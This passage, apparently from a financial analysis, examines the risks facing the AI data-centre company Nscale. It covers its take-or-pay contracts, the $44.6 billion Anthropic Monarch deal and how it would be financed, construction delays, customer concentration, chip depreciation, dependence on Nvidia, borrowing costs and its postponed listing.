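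Nscale says its contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays an agreed price for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. This protects Nscale if the customer's plans change or rental prices fall, but only after Nscale has delivered the capacity. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) explains that the Anthropic deal consists of four contracts, and that payments under them depend on delivery and service availability. Under one of them, Anthropic must also accept the capacity before it pays.

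### The Anthropic project

Anthropic agreed in August to rent about 460 megawatts for six years, for up to $44.6 billion, at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which still has to be built. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* reports that Aker, the Norwegian shareholder, confirmed the contract in a regulatory announcement before the customer was officially named. In October, Resvoll's *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (2026) reported that Anthropic's listing documents also describe large commitments to Nscale.

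Nscale gained the site by agreeing in March to buy its owner, American Intelligence & Power Corp. (AIP). The Information reported at the time that AIP was seven weeks old. AIP was formed by the merger of the site's developer, Fidelis New Energy, and the investment firm 8090 Industries. 8090 had also invested in Nscale, so it had an interest on both sides of the purchase.

Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March to take 1.35 gigawatts of computing power from Nscale. According to a Semafor report relayed by The Next Web, Microsoft dropped its plans for Monarch over the summer during a review of its data centers, and Google declined the capacity after examining its own spending. A letter of intent usually leaves the customer free to walk away, so Anthropic's contract is much stronger, but the contract covers only about a third as much power.

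Before Anthropic pays its full rent, Nscale has to finish the data center buildings, install and test Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and secure enough electricity, which it plans to draw from a power plant on the site. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* reports that the first of three phases is due to start running chips in late 2027. It puts the cost of the complete site at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. These figures probably cover much more than Anthropic's 460 megawatts, since $47 billion would equip almost 1,600 megawatts at the same amount per megawatt as Nscale's loan for Madison, North Carolina.

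Nscale says it must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for Anthropic's data center alone. Rijo found that no lender or investor had committed any of it when Nscale filed in September. Eastmoney reports that Anthropic can end the Monarch contract if Nscale fails to obtain the financing or to bring the project into service on time. Lenders will want a firm contract before they commit, but this one won't be firm until Nscale has the financing.

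The contract would probably support a large loan, though not all of the $30 billion. If Anthropic pays the full $44.6 billion evenly over six years, the rent is $7.4 billion a year. With the same assumptions (Nscale keeps 75% of the rent, a coverage ratio of 1.3 and 7% interest), lenders could provide about $20.4 billion. Nscale would have to get the other $9.6 billion from shareholders, an advance payment by Anthropic or lenders willing to take more risk. The listing was meant to raise up to $3 billion.

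### Late construction

Nscale has already lost a contract at one delayed site. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing power at Loughton, in the east of England, where Nscale planned to install 23,040 GPUs by the first quarter of 2027. Grid officials told Nscale that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, and Microsoft ended the agreement in October. Wheatley also cites a report in The Telegraph that a site in Norway had cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire.

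The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* makes this the main objection to the company's valuation. It acknowledges Nscale's rapid growth and large backlog but calls the company "puny" and a relatively new entrant. In March, soon after the Series C, The Information had already called Nscale the riskiest AI firm. The criticism is fair with regard to the contracts, because 94% of their value was still not active in November.

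Nscale replied that its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem did not affect their other contracts. It is looking for other sources of power for Loughton. The new sites in Portugal and Norway are better evidence for its case because they show that it can bring large clusters into service. An on-site power plant in West Virginia should avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but Nscale must also get the plant running on time.

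If Nscale had borrowed $20 billion at 7% for Monarch and the site opened six months late, it would owe about $700 million of extra interest before any rent arrived. The project's lenders would probably expect the parent company to help, and the revolver is one of the few places where the parent could get that much money quickly. The twelve banks would then be lending to cover a delay, with no customer payment coming soon to repay them. If they considered the delay a material adverse change, they might dispute Nscale's right to draw.

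### Dependence on two customers

Anthropic and Microsoft accounted for up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August. Anthropic's share was 43% and Microsoft's, by subtraction, was 42%. Current revenue is also concentrated. One customer, which EconoTimes does not name, provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025.

Nscale may soon depend even more on Anthropic. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the two companies were discussing another $45 billion deal in October. This would come on top of the existing agreement, according to *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026). If they signed it and nothing else changed, Anthropic would account for about 59% of Nscale's contracts, and Nscale would have another large site to finance.

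Having few customers is less risky when they are financially strong and can't easily leave. Microsoft can almost certainly pay its bills, and take-or-pay terms would make it costly for either customer to abandon a working site. Anthropic's decision to take capacity that Microsoft and Google had turned down also suggests that Nscale can replace a customer when demand is high. Still, both of Microsoft's withdrawals involved capacity that Nscale had not yet delivered, and most of the capacity Nscale has sold is also undelivered.

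The total value of contracts rose by $2.4 billion between the end of August and the November filing, despite the loss of Loughton. If Nscale removed Loughton from the total, it must have signed enough new business to make up for the loss. The new contracts would do little for the revolver's banks in the short run, because Nscale needs customers that are already paying. If a large customer left a working site, the SPV that owns the site would stop sending spare cash to the parent, which would then have less to pay interest on the revolver.

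### Chips that lose value

Nvidia's newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so older ones gradually earn less. Nscale's fixed prices shift most of that risk to the customer while a contract lasts. Contracts average 5.7 years, so the chips will probably have earned most of what they ever will by the time the customer can leave. Their value at that point matters little to a lender that has already recovered its money.

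A borrower may be unable to cover its loan payments if a customer leaves early. In the earlier example, a $1 billion cluster carries an $800 million loan at 7%, which the borrower repays over five years at $195 million a year. After two years it still owes $512 million. Suppose the customer then stops paying, and a new one will pay only $210 million a year instead of $300 million because faster chips are available. After $40 million of running costs, the cluster earns $170 million a year, $25 million less than the loan payments.

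The parent could cover that shortfall for one cluster, perhaps by drawing on the revolver. Covering ten clusters at once would be much harder, and a general fall in rental prices would affect every cluster whose customers had left or were renegotiating. If the lenders instead sold the chips for $400 million, they would lose $112 million. Under a parent guarantee, they could claim that sum from the parent, which also owes money to the revolver's banks.

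### Reliance on Nvidia

Nvidia is Nscale's chip supplier, shareholder, customer and largest source of convertible financing, so a change in Nvidia's plans could affect several parts of Nscale's business at once. Nscale expected to receive the last $1 billion of Nvidia's financing around 16 November, as unsecured convertible notes or non-voting shares.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed its November amendment. Dina cites a report by The Information that venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals after his resignation, and that deals at Nscale and the Australian data center company Firmus depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace.

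Nvidia has good commercial reasons to support Nscale, which plans to buy hundreds of thousands of its GPUs. Nvidia also committed twice as much to the September financing as Nscale first disclosed. But while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell its chips to many other companies, so Nscale depends on Nvidia far more than the reverse. Late chips would affect the revolver much as a late building would, because Nscale would have paid deposits and have no rent coming in to replace that money.

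### Higher borrowing costs

Nscale's customers pay fixed prices, but Nscale has not fixed the cost of most of its future borrowing. Each extra percentage point of interest on a $20 billion loan would cost it $200 million a year, which it could not pass on to Anthropic under a fixed-price contract.

Higher interest rates would also reduce how much Nscale could borrow. In the Monarch example, raising the rate from 7% to 9% cuts the largest possible loan from $20.4 billion to $19.2 billion, a drop of $1.2 billion, which is more than the entire $900 million revolver. If lenders also raised the required coverage ratio from 1.3 to 1.6, the loan would fall by another $3.6 billion to $15.6 billion, and Nscale would have to find $14.4 billion elsewhere.

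The best evidence that Nscale can carry its debt is the pair of investment-grade loans it closed in August, since lenders and rating agencies treated at least some of its projects as fairly safe. But those loans total $3.05 billion, about a tenth of what the Anthropic project needs, and Nscale closed them before AI shares fell in the autumn.

The danger with the revolver is that Nscale uses it instead of a loan that has become too expensive, which would leave less to borrow for the next site's deposit.

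### The postponed listing

In August, Nscale hoped to list as soon as September, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Nscale (2026) announced its public filing on 18 September. The $35 billion figure in some headlines seems to be the hoped-for value of the whole company, not the size of the listing. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) noted that the board included Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, but that the company's potential was still untested.

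By mid-October, investors were asking for the lower valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion, partly because Firmus's attempt to list had failed, according to *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对*, a report on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Nscale had not yet begun its formal presentations to investors and was still answering questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bottom of the investors' range was only about 10% above Nscale's valuation in March, when Anthropic had not yet signed anything.

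On 10 November, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed the first report of a possible delay, which Reuters could not verify. The amendment two days later still had no price range. Later that month, chief operating officer Justin Osofsky told staff that the company would cut nonessential spending and pause hiring for the coming months, except for key jobs. 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026) reports that the workforce had grown from about 300 to 1,100 since the start of the year and that the pause did not apply to data center construction.

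The report that Nscale had moved its listing to early 2027 followed on 3 December. March was the most likely month, but Nscale could still list earlier. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weaker investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to the building problems in Britain and Norway. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two listed neoclouds, had fallen sharply in November. Investors value Nscale by comparing it with these companies, so it would have struggled to get the price it wanted even without its own setbacks.

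More seriously, Nscale said in November that it would need additional financing in the coming year, having previously said that its resources would last at least 12 months, according to Eastmoney. Its cash in hand would cover operating losses for much longer than a year, so it must need the money mainly for construction. Nscale could reduce that need by delaying sites, but it would then risk losing the contracts for them.

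A lower valuation would mean more dilution for existing shareholders when Nscale raises the remaining money. If Nscale sold $9.6 billion of new shares to complete the financing for Anthropic, the buyers would own about 24% of the company at a $30 billion valuation and 38% at $16 billion. Some convertible noteholders are better protected. Forkast reports that the notes led by Third Point convert at a discount of at least 10% to the listing price, and at a valuation of no more than $30 billion. At a 10% discount, each $1 billion of notes would convert into about $1.11 billion of shares.

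The revolver's banks have more reason to care about whether the sale happens than about the price. Even at $16 billion, a listing would bring in cash and could turn billions of dollars of notes into shares. The importance to them of a delay until March depends on the revolver's maturity date, which is undisclosed. With a three-year term, Nscale would have until July 2029 to repay. A 364-day facility would end in July 2027, about four months after a March listing, and any further delay could force Nscale to ask the banks for an extension while it was still looking for the $30 billion.
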